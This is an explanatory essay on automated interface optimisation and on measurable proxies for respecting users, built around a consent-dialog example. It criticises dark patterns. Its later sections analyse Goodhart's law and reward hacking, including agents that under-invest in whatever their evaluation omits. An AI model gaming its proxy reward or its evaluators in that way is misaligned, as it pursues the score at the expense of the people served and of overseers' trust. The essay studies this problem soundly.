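# Choosing measurable proxies for respect and other user-centred values in automated design optimisation

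## How software optimises an interface, and why respect needs a proxy

Automated design optimisation uses software to find the version of an interface that scores best on a chosen measure. The software shows different versions to users, records what they do, and uses those records to choose which version to show next. Companies use it on web pages, checkout forms and adverts, and researchers have used it on virtual-reality keyboards. It works well when the software can count what the designer wants. Software can't count respect for the user directly, so a team that wants a respectful interface has to choose something countable as a proxy.

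Suppose a news site has to ask its readers for permission to track them for advertising. A dialog covers the article with a request, a button to accept and some way to refuse. The designers want the dialog to be respectful, meaning roughly that readers understand the request and can easily refuse it (philosophers and psychologists have more careful definitions). They cannot measure that directly, but someone on the team argues that people answer a clear, polite request quickly, so they set software to find the version that readers accept fastest. A month later, the typical reader agrees in under two seconds. This could be because the dialog is courteous or because readers cannot find the way to refuse.

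Respect is the target value here, meaning what the designers want the interface to achieve. Quick acceptance is the proxy, the measurable quantity they use in its place.

### The loop

The designers begin by deciding what the software may change. Say they allow four wordings of the request, three colour schemes, two positions on the screen, a refuse button that sits either on the first screen or behind a "Settings" link, and a tracking box that starts either empty or ticked. These options combine into 96 versions, which make up the design space. The optimiser, the procedure that picks or generates designs to raise the proxy, selects a version, and the site shows it to some readers. The site logs whether each reader accepts, refuses, opens the settings or leaves, and when.

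Next the software turns those records into a score. Agreement speed, the time between a request appearing and the user accepting it, exists only for people who agree, so a version that drove away everyone but the most eager would look very fast. Suppose the designers avoid this problem by scoring each showing 1 if the user accepts within three seconds and 0 otherwise, then taking the average. The optimiser compares the averages and picks the next version to show, and the cycle repeats until the traffic budget runs out or the score stops rising.

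*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao, Belo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle for interfaces that adapt to one person. Each design x in the design space X has a value f(x) on some user-centred metric, and the optimiser looks for the design x* with the best value. Respect would be a different function, V(x), which does not appear in the loop, so any gain in respect has to come through f.

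### Five ways to choose the next version

The simplest method is an A/B test. As *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) explains, the site splits its traffic randomly and evenly between the existing version and a new one, waits for a large enough sample, and keeps whichever does better on a key metric. If half the readers are shown a grey accept button and half a green one at random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the button. A person then decides what to test next. With 96 versions this process is slow, and testing one change at a time will miss a green button that works only with the shortest wording.

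A bandit automates that decision. The name comes from slot machines. Each version of the dialog is like an arm with an unknown payout, and the software has to divide its pulls between the arm that looks best and arms it has hardly tried. Thompson sampling is a common way to do this. Suppose 400 of 1,000 readers quickly accepted the green version and 7 of 20 the blue one. Green leads by 40% to 35%, but 20 readers are too few to be confident that blue is worse. For each new reader, the software draws a plausible acceptance rate at random for each version, given the data so far, and shows the version with the higher draw. Blue would have the higher draw about a third of the time, so readers would keep seeing it until its rate was clearer. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes a bandit that ran at Amazon on a promotional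 message with 48 possible layouts. After a week it had raised conversions, the share of visitors who take the desired action, by 21% over the median layout. Spotify deliberately leaves bandits out of its product-testing software, reasoning that a bandit maximises the one metric it receives and takes no account of any other.

Bayesian optimisation suits settings that can take any value in a range, and trials that are few or expensive. The designers might let the refuse button take any size from tiny to large, and the dialog appear at any point in the first ten seconds. From the combinations already tried, the software builds a surrogate model, which estimates the score of every untried combination and how uncertain each estimate is. A formula called the acquisition function then rates how useful each untried combination would be to test. The software shows users the highest-rated one and refines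 the model with their responses. The method needs fewer trials than its rivals, but Liao and colleagues point out that it usually starts without data, so real people have to put up with random designs at first. They therefore trained their optimiser on simulated users first.

Evolutionary search treats each version of a dialog as a string of choices, like a genome. The software discards versions that score poorly and uses those that score well as parents. A new dialog might take its wording and colours from one parent and its button position from the other, and occasionally the software changes one choice at random. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes a run on a site that connects people with online education programmes. The site's designers supplied options for nine page elements, which made 381,024 possible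 combinations. Over 60 days the system tested 111 of them in 599,008 user interactions, and found one that converted 8.22% of visitors, against 5.61% for the original. A separate A/B test afterwards measured a gain of 43.5%. Much of the gain came from colours that drew the eye to the search box and made the button easy to see, which seems harmless. Changing "Request Info" to "Get Started" also helped, though the new label is arguably vaguer about what the click does.

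Reinforcement learning can plan a series of interface changes. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls bandits and Bayesian optimisation myopic because they do not. A reinforcement learner works with a state (such as the reader's device and what they did with the dialog last time), an action (a change to the interface) and a reward, and it learns which action in each state leads to the most reward in the long run. On the news site, it could learn that showing a small banner on the first visit and a bigger one after each refusal gets most people to accept by the fifth visit. Defining the reward is the hard part, as Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for the Intelligent Adaptation of User Interfaces*, because success could mean efficiency, engagement or some mixture. They used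 a model's predictions of engagement as the reward, so their software optimises an estimate of engagement, which is itself a proxy.

People have usually supplied the parts for all five methods, but language models can now write those too. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) at Meta used a language model to draft advertising text and a second model, trained on old A/B tests, to rank the drafts. After human review, a bandit chose among 50 candidates on live traffic. The best machine-refined advert drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human one. The advert that the ranking model scored highest came 43rd out of 50, which shows the risk of trusting a predicted score without a live test. *A/B Agent* (2026) uses a language-model agent to propose new strategies for recommendation systems, with live tests that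 track sales, orders, clicks and watch time.

The news site's designers could read 96 dialogs in an afternoon and strike out the ones they disliked. Once a model writes the dialogs, the design space is anything the model can produce, so the designers can no longer review every option.

### What teams count

The running example uses speed as its proxy. Speed works well as a proxy in keyboard design because people typing nearly always want to type faster, but a consent dialog is partly meant to let people think their decision over. *Dark Patterns*, an article for practitioners in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that frictionless design removes moments when people might reflect and decide against something. Speed is still easy to measure, and Optsens, a small vendor of consent banners, lists average time to a decision among the results of each test.

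For consent requests, the more common measure is acceptance rate, the share of users who agree. A commercial tool like the one described in consentmanager's *Working with A/B-Testing and Optimization* optimises either this rate alone or a balance between it and the share of visitors who leave. Shops similarly count purchases.

*Adaptive User Interface Generation Through Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Xue and Song, 2024) describes its reward as a measure of user satisfaction and computes it from behaviour such as how often people click and how long they stay. People click and stay when they are enjoying an interface, but also when they are trying to work out how to leave it.

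Measures of short-term satisfaction ask users for their opinion during use or just after it, through star ratings, thumbs-up buttons or questionnaires. The form of the question is itself a design decision. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of collecting opinions with 360 participants, and they treat measuring preferences as an interface problem before a modelling one. A rating also covers only what the person noticed, so a reader who never saw the ticked box will not mark the dialog down for it.

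Return visits take the longest to measure and probably carry the most information about how people feel afterwards. *Dark Patterns* recommends user retention as a check on click-through rate for this reason. But people also return to a site when they have no alternative, for example because it is the only one with the local news.

Teams like all of these measures because they cost little to collect, are mostly fast, and cover every user, or nearly every user in the case of ratings. An optimiser needs a number after every trial, and interviewing people about 599,008 interactions is impractical. Trust and understanding are hard to observe online at all. The usual business measures also track the business's goals rather than the user's. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drew nine design goals from common sales and marketing indicators, including revenue, conversion rate,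 time on site, returning visitors and advertising clicks. None of the nine measures whether customers understood what they were agreeing to.

### When the score and the value part company

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. On the news site, faster dialogs may well have been more respectful at the start, when the slow ones were mostly the confusing ones. But the optimiser searches for whatever is fastest, and a dialog can be fast because the wording is clear or because refusing takes four clicks. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the target value, or that damage it. It can happen without anyone intending it.

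*Dark Patterns* gives the example of a search engine that tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on its adverts. Clicks go up because fewer people can tell that they are adverts. The click-through rate is available at once, but any loss of trust appears later and elsewhere. The article argues more broadly that a team fixed on A/B results can end up with manipulative designs that nobody intended. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how AI agents cope with manipulative pages, cites an experiment in which cookie banners without an opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. An optimiser scored on acceptance would very likely choose such a banner if its design space included one.

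Deceptive design means interface choices that steer people into decisions against their interests or intentions. Much of the literature calls these choices dark patterns, and *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) includes pressure as well as misdirection in its definition. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines them by their effect on a person's ability to make a free and informed choice, whatever the designer intended. This definition suits automated design, where there may be no intention behind the design. The paper merges 262 patterns from academic, practitioner and regulatory lists into 65, under five broad strategies.

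Interface interference uses the look or layout of a page to favour some actions over others, as with a bright accept button beside a pale grey refusal, or a tracking box that starts out ticked. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. Putting the refuse button behind "Settings" is a mild case, and making people go through six pages of switches would be worse. Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the decision, as when a dialog mentions only after acceptance that the site shares data with hundreds of companies. Forced action requires people to do something extra to get what they came for, such as accepting tracking to read an article. Social engineering exploits common biases and the wish to fit in, for instance with a line about how many other readers have already accepted. Nagging, the repeated banner from the reinforcement-learning example,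 was a separate strategy in an earlier version of the scheme, but Gray and colleagues now classify it as forced action.

Of the site's 96 dialogs, 72 hide the refuse button, tick the box in advance, or do both. The optimiser treats these no differently from the other 24 and keeps whichever score best. The winner might still be one of the 24, with a short, honest sentence and two equal buttons, but a log entry of "accepted, 1.8 seconds" would look the same either way. The evidence therefore needs to show when a rise in the proxy is also a rise in respect.

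## How respect has been defined and measured

Design researchers have taken their definitions of respect from philosophy, where the definitions sometimes conflict. Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2022) collect more than a dozen in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*. The sense that matters for design is giving weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to treat them. Seymour and colleagues mostly set aside the sense in which people respect a good pianist.

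### Kinds of respect

Directive respect means treating a rule or a stated wish as binding. A news site shows it if a reader refuses tracking on Monday and the site doesn't ask again on Tuesday. In *Respectful Things*, Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2018) call the same idea "direct respect" when discussing smart-home devices, and add that the device has to follow the rule in the spirit the user intended. A device can also fail by offering no setting for something its owner might object to.

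Obstacle respect means taking account of something because it could harm or hinder you, as a hiker does when backing away from a dangerous animal. Van Kleek and colleagues apply the term to devices that earn money from their owners' data, where the maker has to consider owners because they could interfere with the profit. A news site shows obstacle respect if it softens its consent dialog only because irritated readers leave.

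Institutional respect means following the customs of an institution, whatever one thinks of the people in it. An email assistant does this when it suggests "Dear Professor" in a message to a university.

Recognition respect means changing one's behaviour in light of some fact about the situation. Van Kleek and colleagues stress that nobody has to state the fact explicitly. For example, a smart speaker might learn from how its owner treats guests that it should not read the owner's calendar aloud to a visitor.

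Care respect, a concept from the feminist philosopher Robin Dillon, means responding to a particular person's needs and promoting their well-being. Seymour and colleagues give the deliberately contentious example of a thermostat that stops its owner from setting the heating dangerously low to save money. Immanuel Kant held that people must treat one another as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Many of his readers take this to rule out overriding someone's choice for their own good, which would make the thermostat disrespectful. Van Kleek and colleagues mostly side with Kant, since they put a person's ability to understand and influence their own circumstances ahead of care.

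One feature can show several kinds of respect and disrespect at once. Seymour and colleagues point out that Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests text for emails, respects the writer's time but also leaves them less room to answer in their own way and presents replying to a friend as a chore. They also separate respect from politeness. Offering an older person a seat is considerate, but it can imply that they are not capable of standing. Forcing a tutorial on people who could have worked the program out for themselves has a similar effect.

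This makes a single score for respect awkward, because whoever builds it has to decide which kind of respect counts. Averaging is also a problem because Kant's duty is owed to each person, so treating 95% of readers well doesn't make up for hiding a dialog's refuse button from everyone using a screen reader. Van Kleek and colleagues go further, writing that trust and respect "are not measurable features of a technical system" because they emerge from relationships. But they also distinguish having respect from behaving in ways that show it. Software can behave in those ways, and people can observe whether it does.

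### An attempt to score respect for autonomy

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, tries to quantify one part of respect, namely respect for autonomy. Recommender systems are software that chooses what to show people, such as the posts in a feed. Varshney starts from two conditions that nearly all theories of autonomy accept: liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity to act intentionally). He thinks both are at risk because recommenders steer people and the services that run them often offer a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Computer scientists had mathematical definitions of fairness and privacy by then, but he found none for autonomy.

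He borrows a measure from self-determination theory, which holds that people thrive when they satisfy three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection to others). Autonomy is the most important. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires such as the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which covers how well people's actions fit their own values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how far they resist control by others.

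The index scores a person. Varshney proposes to score a technology by aggregating the index over the people who use it, as earlier researchers had done with products for older adults. He gives no formula, but the simplest version would be an average:

A(x) = (1/n) × [a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + aₙ(x)]

Here aᵢ(x) is the score of user i after using design x. Designers could then build systems to raise A, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which software learns from people's judgements of its output. He leaves open whether an abstract definition could serve the same purpose without questionnaires.

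The index is poorly suited to interface design because it measures a fairly stable personal trait, which a two-second dialog is unlikely to change. A site with independent-minded readers would score well however it treated them. Assigning versions at random would remove that problem, but the score would still describe the readers' autonomy, and only indirectly how the site treated them.

In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts uses the same theory to criticise engagement metrics. If an exercise app works, its users may learn to exercise without it, so falling use can be a sign of success. She suggests questionnaires about whether people feel their psychological needs are met. Researchers have already adapted some of these questionnaires for software, and this kind of measure seems a better fit for an interface than a trait index.

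### Asking people whether they felt respected

The most direct questionnaire comes from the research organisation IDinsight. *Measuring felt respect for dignity in service interactions* describes a five-item scale about one recent encounter with a provider. The items cover whether people felt the provider treated them with dignity and listened to their requests, and whether they felt respected, valued and supported. The researchers surveyed 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China about encounters with medical professionals, financial services, and police or security forces.

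The five items behave as one measure. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for this, compares the variance of the separate items with the variance of the total score:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total)

where k is the number of items. It approaches 1 when people who score high on one item score high on the rest. The scale reached 0.91, and it stayed above 0.7 in each country, setting and demographic group. With five items of similar variance, 0.91 implies an average correlation of about 0.67 between any two of them. That is high, although "respected", "valued" and "treated with dignity" are close to synonyms, and a questionnaire that asks nearly the same thing five times will get consistent answers.

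To check validity, the researchers compared the scale with published scales for self-dehumanisation, happiness, self-efficacy, self-integrity and cultural outlook. The correlations ranged from 0.10 (negligible) to 0.80 (strong). Scores were not related to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, which is reassuring because people often give flattering answers in surveys about service. But all of these checks compare one questionnaire with another, so they can't show whether the score drops when a provider does something disrespectful that the person never notices. The encounters were also with human services, so the scale may not work the same way for a dialog box.

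Other dignity measures include aspects that the five items omit. CRS's *Measuring Respect for Human Dignity* (2025) presents two measures that the aid agency developed with the University of Notre Dame because aid organisations put dignity in their mission statements but had not systematically measured it. The Pulte Institute's *Measuring Respect for Human Dignity* reports that the pilot included fairness, non-humiliation, inclusion and safety. In hospital research, *Development of the Inpatient Dignity Scale* reports four separate factors from surveys of 442 patients in Japan, 430 in Singapore and 500 in England: respect as a human being, respect for personal feelings and time, respect for privacy, and respect for autonomy. A consent dialog could do well on feelings and time but badly on privacy, and a single felt-respect score would not show the difference.

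The inpatient scale also measures patients' expectations separately from their satisfaction. In *Psychometric Properties of the Greek Version of the Inpatient Dignity Scale*, Gkarliaridou, Matziou and colleagues (2026) kept this separation when they tested the scale on 280 dialysis patients. It would be useful online too, because people who have seen many bad cookie banners may expect little and be satisfied with one that is only slightly bad.

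People also differ in what they mean by words such as "dignity", so two people who give the same survey answer may be reporting different things. IDinsight collected 4,374 stories about dignity in the United States. Most participants described dignity in terms of respectful relationships, but IDinsight's *Qualitative experiences of dignity in the United States* reports that many also meant self-respect or integrity.

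### Asking people what they want from a consent form

Another approach is to ask users which values an interface should serve and how much each should count. Van Schaik and Renaud (2025), in *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, did this for online consent forms in two studies. They focused on unemployed people, who get less security training than employees and may find it harder to refuse consent when money depends on it.

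The first study used laddering interviews with 13 unemployed people in the UK. In a laddering interview, the researcher asks what a form should provide and then why that matters, to find the value behind each concrete feature. For example, someone might ask for bullet points because they want to spend less effort. The interviews produced five values: control, avoiding uncertainty, avoiding loss, minimising effort, and fairness.

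In the second study, 102 unemployed and 102 employed people weighed these values using the analytic hierarchy process, which replaces one hard ranking with many easy comparisons. Five values make ten pairs, and for each pair a participant judges which value matters more and by how much. In the standard method, the answers fill a matrix A, where the entry in row i and column j is how many times as important value i is as value j. The weights are the vector w that solves Aw = λw for the largest λ.

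The method also detects inconsistent answers. Someone who rates control three times as important as fairness, and fairness twice as important as effort, should rate control six times as important as effort. The consistency ratio measures how far the answers deviate from this rule, and the usual limit is 0.10. Only 27% to 36% of the cases met it. Between 63% and 69% met a looser limit of 0.20, and the pattern of results was the same at both limits. Still, it seems that many people do not have a stable set of weights.

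Minimising effort ranked first by a clear margin, followed by avoiding uncertainty and avoiding loss. Control and fairness ranked low, and the employed and unemployed groups did not differ. Van Schaik and Renaud were surprised that control ranked low, because consent forms are based on the assumption that people want control over their data. They suggest that people may be making a reasonable trade-off, given how often the forms appear and how much work they take, and that people may have come to expect unfair treatment.

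If that is right, the weights partly reflect what people have learned to settle for after using bad consent forms. If a news site fed them to an optimiser, it would prioritise reducing effort and could favour a single large "Accept" button. The study itself had the more careful aim of shortening forms while keeping the information people want, and then testing whether people understand the result.

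In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge objects to letting stakeholders' values shape measures. Philosophers who favour this approach assume that there are many ways to reach a sound measure, one for each group's values. He argues that nobody has shown this, and that seismologists had to disregard stakeholder values to quantify earthquake size. He also doubts that well-being scales are quantitative, since the step from 3 to 4 would have to be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. One case from physical science is weak evidence about questionnaires, but the doubt about step sizes also applies to design. An optimiser that averages ratings treats the steps as equal, and could rank one dialog above another only because of that assumption.

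### Checking the proxies one by one

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. There is little direct evidence about how well most of the proxies that teams use or might use capture respect, but anyone can ask what besides respect would produce the same number.

**Agreement speed** penalises confusing dialogs, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the request, and a site can improve it by asking until people give in. Five readers might each accept the news site's request in 1.8 seconds for different reasons. The first has read a short, clear sentence and is happy with it. The second trusts the newspaper and hasn't read anything, like the participant in van Schaik and Renaud's interviews who said of well-known companies, "I tend to just trust it anyway." The third clicks "Accept" on every banner out of habit. The fourth has refused on the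 last three visits and is tired of the question. The fifth would have refused but saw only one button. The log is identical for all five, although only the first reader's speed comes from clear wording. Another participant in the same interviews thought a consent form should take two or three minutes to read and understand. By that standard, a median of two seconds means that almost nobody is reading.

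**Acceptance rate** captures willingness to agree, including when people judge that the service is worth the data, but it doesn't show why they agreed. One participant called handing over data a "deal with the devil" and accepted anyway in order to use the service. Maximising acceptance is a problem even when the design is honest, because some readers don't want tracking and a respectful dialog helps them to refuse. The right acceptance rate is therefore the share who would agree if they understood the request and could easily decline. That share could be 30%, but nobody knows it in advance. An optimiser set to maximise acceptance will exceed it, most easily by removing the refuse button.

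**Short-term satisfaction** ratings pick up rudeness, confusion and wasted time, though they also depend on what people expected. They miss whatever people did not notice, so a hidden pre-ticked box does not lower a dialog's rating. *How to Assess Inpatient Dignity With the APREMDI Scale* warns that routine satisfaction measures in hospitals may also miss subtle losses of privacy, autonomy and respect.

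**Felt respect.** Asking directly about respect is better than asking about satisfaction, because a person can be satisfied with a quick transaction and still feel that nobody listened to them. But it also fails to detect deception, and flattery can inflate the scores. A dialog that opens with "We value your privacy" may well raise scores on the item about feeling valued, whatever the site then does with the data. The item about listening to requests barely applies to a dialog that doesn't let readers make any.

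A site can measure comprehension by asking a sample of readers what they have just agreed to and counting the correct answers. This captures something the earlier measures miss, and tricking people tends to lower the score. But understanding is only part of consent. A reader may understand that the site will share their data with hundreds of companies and still have no other way to read the article. Designers can also raise the score by putting the facts covered by the quiz in large type and leaving the others in small print. And because reading takes effort, which people most want to avoid, a site that pursued comprehension alone might burden them with a long explanation.

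**Later regret.** Researchers can survey people some weeks afterwards to ask whether they would make the same choice again. This comes closest to measuring whether the choice fitted their considered wishes, and it gives them time to find out what happened. One interview participant had noticed a service using their location and said, "I don't remember consenting to that." But people can't regret a use of their data that they never discover, so a site that conceals its practices well will produce less regret. People may also regret a fair choice that turned out badly, or forget the dialog, and their answers come too late to guide an optimiser that picks a new version every few minutes.

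**Equal effort to refuse** compares the clicks, time and searching needed to refuse with those needed to accept. A team can count the clicks before any user sees the dialog, and the measure comes close to Kant's demand not to manoeuvre people into a choice. It doesn't measure whether the text is true or clear. A site could require one click for either answer but still make refusal sound shameful, or repeat the request every morning. It could also equalise the effort by making acceptance as tedious as refusal.

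Comprehension and equal effort seem the soundest of these measures, partly because each catches some problems that the other misses. The quiz would catch misleading text paired with two equal buttons, and the click count would catch a clear explanation with no way to decline. This is a reason to use several measures together. Agreement speed and acceptance rate seem the weakest, and they are also the easiest to collect.

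### Whether a proxy can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think the trouble with a measure starts before anyone games it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a European holiday who would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their fitness trackers. He calls this value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version of those values, usually a number, in their surroundings. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their decisions. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a shorter account he gave around the release of his book *The Score*, in which the simplified version "takes over".

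Nguyen mainly argues that metrics fit people poorly because institutions need numbers that are easy to count and mean the same thing everywhere, which leaves out whatever is particular to one place or person. People normally arrive at good values by trying one, seeing how their life goes, and adjusting. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he was miserable chasing difficulty grades, so he switched to climbing gracefully and enjoyed it. Someone who takes a metric as given never makes that adjustment. Agreeing to the metric doesn't help much either. He compares it to clicking through a phone's licence agreement, where people technically consent but have no say over the terms.

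Groups are vulnerable too, and their members can find the change hard to notice. In what he calls application capture, people keep describing their values in the same words but use a metric to make each decision. The news site's designers could talk sincerely about respect in every meeting and still ship whichever dialog had the best agreement speed.

Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, and he exempts proxies that people keep under reflective control. Someone may count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier, and change or drop the target if they don't.

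Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that metrics distort values, but points out that proxies also let people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. He thinks the main question is therefore under what conditions maximising a proxy does harm. In his model, the true value depends on many features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy then drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level.

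Whether that is harmful depends on the starting point. His example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), which for a consent dialog could be ease and understanding. The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the proxy counts only ease, maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is worse for a team that began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better for one that began at (2, 2), with a total of 4. The best possible total is about 6.64.

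He generalises this with two conditions. Minimal Balance holds when, in the best achievable states, at least one feature that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance seems likely to hold for consent. If readers currently understand a little of what they agree to, a dialog that nobody understands would probably be worse, however fast it was. The results concern the long run and don't cover how soon the damage arrives.

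Neth presents this as support for Nguyen, but adds that "using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard." His most practical remedy is to stop optimising when the true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. This is close to the periodic review that Nguyen allows, although Nguyen would still see a loss if a team had come to think of respect only in the metric's terms, even if it optimised gently. Both remedies require someone to judge whether things are getting better or worse, which Neth concedes is difficult when the effects are delayed or have other causes. On the news site, the software could compare scores thousands of times before anyone asks a reader what they thought they had agreed to.

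## What theory says about optimising a proxy

This example uses invented figures for four versions of the news site's dialog. Comprehension is the share of accepting readers who can correctly say what they agreed to, and reversal is the share who later withdraw their agreement.

| Dialog (invented) | Time to agree | Comprehension | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain text, two equal buttons | 9 s | 70% | 8% |
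| B: the same, but shorter | 6 s | 74% | 7% |
| C: refusal behind an extra click | 3 s | 31% | 29% |
| D: agreement ticked in advance | 1 s | 9% | 46% |

An optimiser that starts from A and searches for speed finds B first. Readers finish three seconds sooner, understand slightly more and change their minds slightly less often, so a team that checked its proxy at this point would have good reason to trust it. Moving to C saves another three seconds but lowers comprehension by 43 points. Moving to D saves two more seconds, but only about one in eleven readers who accept knows what they agreed to. In the log, these changes appear only as steady progress, from 9 seconds to 6, 3 and 1.

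### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that can make a useful metric fail under selection.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric M equals the goal G plus random error, so choosing the dialog with the highest M partly selects for large positive error. If goal and error follow bell curves with the same spread, a dialog that scores 2 points above average on M will typically be only 1 point above average on G. The top-scoring dialog still tends to have a higher G than one picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats this variant as the easiest to handle, because a team can estimate how much of a high score is error and correct for it.

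That reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same formula with errors that are occasionally enormous. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, G falls as M rises among the top-scoring options. Consent dialogs could easily have such errors, since a trick such as a pre-ticked box saves far more time than any improvement in wording. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't observe these extreme errors beforehand, so they can't locate the point where value starts to fall and need to limit how hard they optimise.

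In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the metric outside the range where its relationship to the goal has been observed. A straight line through A and B predicts about 81% comprehension at one second, but D achieves 9%. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The team's model may be too simple, as the straight line is, or the relationship itself may change past some boundary. For a dialog, one such boundary is the time it takes to read the text.

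Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. Among honest dialogs, speed and understanding go together because clear wording improves both. Hiding the refuse button makes people faster without helping them understand. In the crudest form, someone manipulates the metric itself, for example by starting the timer only when the reader first moves the mouse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a subtler example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

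Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If the news site paid an outside firm by the second saved, the firm would have a reason to supply D and keep quiet about how it worked.

These mechanisms often occur together. D is extreme, it breaks the causal link, and a supplier might choose it on purpose. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which has no aims, would also find it. Telling the mechanisms apart matters in practice because more traffic will reduce sampling error but won't correct the problem caused by a ticked box.

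### Leaving something out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit some of what people value. As in Neth's model, resources are limited. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because until then the optimiser can keep shifting resources from omitted attributes to those the proxy includes.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser ends at about 7.07 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. A feed that began at 3, 3, 6 and 6 could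 therefore rise from a total of 18 to 20 before falling to 14.1.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. These conditions typically hold when further gains in an attribute become less valuable or harder to achieve. Any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they began, whichever optimiser the designers use.

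Comprehension can't fall below 0%, so its loss in the dialog example has a limit. The loss of trust, or of money through a misunderstood agreement, could be much larger. For an interface, the useful part of the theorem is probably the direction of the effect rather than the unlimited loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. The optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in value. They concede that this is hard when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Or people can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes where improvement currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. Small steps then raise total value, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources or move too far between reviews. If it might waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is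 to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. A bandit that reallocates traffic every few minutes while a team reviews it monthly would probably move too far between reviews.

Work from 2026 extends the argument to agents under evaluation. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove that an agent optimising a limited set of evaluation signals must under-invest in the dimensions of quality those signals omit. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) answers the objection that one sophisticated judge could assess everything at once. It argues that if the judge outputs a single score, the agent can improve in only one direction, however complex the judge is inside. This argument bears on any plan to have a language model rate dialogs for respect, but it may go too far.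 Total value in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is also a single number, and optimising it would be fine, so the damage comes from a score that weights the dimensions wrongly.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving a proxy could ever make the true reward worse. Their definition compares policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there is any pair of policies π and π′ with

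J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable. In the dialog example, suppose we treat comprehension as the true reward. Speed is then hackable, because C is faster than B but people understand it less. If A and B are the only options, speed is unhackable.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together but gets half their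 score. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

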